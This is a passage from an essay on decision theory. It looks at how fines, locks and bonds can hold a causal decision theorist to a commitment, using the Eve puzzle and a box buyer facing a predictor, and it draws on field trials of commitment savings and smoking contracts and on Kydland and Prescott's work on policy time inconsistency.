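One large fine for exceeding a limit is less reliable. Suppose that Eve must pay 10 if she takes more than twenty pieces in total. She has taken twenty, and Satan offers her the next one. Let s be her probability that she will refuse every piece after that. If she is sure that her present choice won't affect the later ones, then:

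Value of taking − value of refusing = 2^(−21) − 10 × s

If she is certain to take at least one later piece, s is 0. She will pay the fine whether or not she takes this piece, so she may as well take it. Raising the fine to 1,000 makes no difference, because it is still multiplied by zero. Once she has gone over the limit, the fine also gives her no reason to refuse more pieces.

Eve would stop, though, if she had even a little confidence in herself. If she thinks there is a one in twenty million chance that she will refuse all the later pieces, the expected fine outweighs the twenty-first piece. The single fine therefore works only if she thinks she might stop, while fines on each piece work even if she is sure that she won't.

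Jamie Dreier's point to Arntzenius and colleagues implies that either arrangement can still fail if Eve has a tiny independent chance of taking each piece by accident. By a standard theorem of probability, with probability 1 she accidentally takes infinitely many pieces if these chances add up to infinity, and only finitely many if their sum is finite.

If she has a one in ten million chance of slipping at every piece, the sum of those chances grows without limit. She has about a 63 per cent chance of slipping at least once in the first ten million pieces, and she will keep slipping after that. A binding a thousand times more reliable would only delay the first slip. But if the chance starts at one in ten million and halves with each piece, the sum is two in ten million, and she will almost certainly never slip.

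The failures must also be independent to do this much damage. Suppose a lock on the apple has a one in ten million chance of failing, and either holds for every late piece or fails for all of them. Eve's expected loss is 10 × 0.0000001, or one millionth. She would be far better off with this lock than with one that had the same chance of failing independently at each piece.

Mistakes in collecting the fines are easier to deal with. If the collector misses half the late pieces at random and Eve can't tell which ones he will miss, she counts each fine at half its size, so doubling the fines restores their effect. If she can see when he is away, however, she will take the infinitely many pieces that Satan offers then, and no increase in the fines will help.

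Another difficulty is that if Eve can accept a commitment device at any time, she could put off accepting it forever. Suppose that before each piece, someone offers to bind her to take no more. Accepting now is good, but taking one more piece and accepting the next offer would be slightly better. Meacham notes that even when Eve can bind herself at every piece, the theory still permits choices that lead to disaster, though it no longer requires them. An offer she could accept only before the first piece would give her no reason to wait.

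### Savings accounts and lost deposits

Economists have tested commitment devices on people who struggle to save, exercise or give up smoking. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006) designed a savings account for a bank in the Philippines in which clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a goal they had chosen. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and a month later offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, of whom 202 (28.4 per cent) accepted.

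According to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, the trial assigned half the sample to the commitment group, a quarter to a group that received marketing, and a quarter to a comparison group. After a year, bank savings in the commitment group had risen by about 80 per cent relative to the comparison group. This figure includes people who turned the account down, so it measures the effect of offering the account.

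Clients varied widely around the average. Hofmann reports in *When Commitment Fails*, a World Bank blog post, that half of the 202 who opened an account deposited nothing after the opening balance. The account prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits. Some clients had chosen to lock their money until they reached a target amount, so their first deposit could stay locked indefinitely.

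Hofmann, who now publishes as Anett John, tested an account that also penalised people for missing deposits. The trial included 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines. Some were offered an account with regular instalments, which let them choose their savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Others were offered an account that restricted withdrawals, and a comparison group was offered neither. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 27 per cent of those offered the instalment account took it, against 42 per cent for the account that restricted withdrawals.

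In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) found that the instalment account had a large effect on average savings, but that 55 per cent of the clients who took it defaulted and lost money. She suggests that they may have chosen penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems. The buyer with a $1 fine is in a similar position, since he pays the fine and still makes the purchase it was meant to prevent.

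Penalties have also failed in studies of health. In a 2010 trial by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, smokers in the Philippines deposited their own money and lost it if they failed to quit. Smokers who were offered the contract were more likely to quit, but Hofmann notes that 66 per cent of those who signed it failed and lost their savings. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025), by Laura Derksen and colleagues, compared similar deposits with ordinary appointments for HIV tests in Malawi. The appointments more than doubled the rate of testing, while many of the men who put down a deposit lost it.

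A study of gym visits raises doubts about whether people choose suitable commitments. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts that rewarded them only if they went often enough, and others that rewarded them only if they stayed away. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Wanting a commitment device is therefore poor evidence that it will help. The buyer who binds himself on Monday to buy a box also mistakenly chooses an unhelpful commitment, but he does so by calculating correctly under CDT.

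Most of these studies concern people whose preferences change or conflict, such as a saver who plans to put money aside and then prefers to spend it. The buyer, by contrast, wants as much money as possible on both days, and Eve's values never change. We therefore can't use the rates at which savers accept and abandon their contracts to estimate how often a strict follower of CDT would benefit from a device. Such an agent can work out in advance that the fine must exceed $2, whereas John's clients had to guess how tempted they would be. The trials are better evidence about the devices themselves, since a penalty can be too small, or a lock can block the wrong choice, whatever the reason for needing the device.

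### A planner who never changes its aims

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a closer parallel to the causal agent. They argued that a government with fixed aims and an understanding of how its policies work can still do badly by always choosing the best policy for its current situation, because people anticipate its later choices and act on what they expect.

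In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses exist there, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know the government will do this, so they build there. The following numbers are invented to show the structure.

| Outcome | Value to society |
|---|---|
| No houses on the plain | 0 |
| Houses with flood protection | −2 |
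| Houses without flood protection | −6 |

Suppose builders will put houses on a flood plain only if they expect the government to protect them. Once the houses are standing, the government pays for levees because the result is −2 with them and −6 without. The builders foresee this and build, so the result is −2. If the government could commit to leaving the plain unprotected, nobody would build and the result would be 0. A law against building there would have the same effect.

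Like the traveller in the desert, the government keeps the same values, but somebody else decides what to do by predicting its later choice. Once people have built the houses, the government can no longer influence whether they build, so it has an ordinary causal reason to change its policy. This differs from the buyer's case, because the buyer can't influence the boxes on either Monday or Tuesday.

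A law is a weak commitment device if the government can repeal it as soon as the houses go up. Kydland and Prescott therefore favoured arrangements that make policy rules slow and difficult to change. For example, they said Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. The government could still change the rules, but not in time to respond to what people had just done.

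### Keeping the device in force at a reasonable price

The buyer has the same kind of reason to undo his commitment. If he has bound himself to buy neither box, on Tuesday he would pay at least 50 cents to be released, because a box looks worth at least that much more than its price. If a fine enforces the commitment, its collector would gain by accepting 40 cents to waive it, since the fine brings in nothing as long as the buyer declines the boxes. If the buyer foresees this on Monday, he knows the fine won't protect him.

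A device is therefore more secure when the person enforcing it would lose by waiving it. In the desert case, the driver could hold the bond herself. Once they reach the city, she has no reason to release the traveller for less than the $1,000 he owes her, and he has no reason to offer more. In the box case, an automatic payment that nobody could cancel before Wednesday would do the same.

How early an agent needs the device depends on what the device has to change. The traveller's bond has to influence the driver, so it is useless if he signs it after she has driven off. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent likewise has to commit to taking one box before the prediction is made. A device that forbids the buyer to take a box can come after the seller's prediction, because it protects him by stopping the purchase, but he has to accept it before he starts to evaluate the purchase as his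 present act.

How much a commitment device is worth depends on what the agent would otherwise lose. On Monday, a binding commitment to buy neither box is worth at most 20 cents to the buyer, because he could cancel the sale for that amount. A device that costs $5 to set up isn't worth having for one offer, but if it also covers every later offer, and he would otherwise pay 20 cents each time, it becomes worthwhile after 25 rounds. Eve would give up almost 10 units of utility for a reliable set of fines, and the traveller would pay up to $999,000 for his bond.

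*Functional Decision Theory* objects that relying on improvised precommitments is "inelegant, expensive, and impractical", because an agent needs foresight and may have to spend resources on them. The expense is sometimes small. A bond that the traveller never forfeits may require only paperwork, and courts already enforce contracts for other reasons. The need for foresight is harder to avoid. If the seller made her prediction in secret and offered the boxes without warning, the buyer would have no earlier chance to seek a restriction.

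The buyer could protect himself from sellers he had never heard of by accepting a permanent fine on buying closed boxes from anyone. But the fine would also stop him from buying from sellers who couldn't predict him. Suppose such a seller puts $3 in one of two $1 boxes at random. Both he and an observer would calculate an expected profit of 50 cents from buying either box. If he met three of these sellers for every one who could predict him, the fine would cost him $1.50 in missed profits for every 25 cents it saved.
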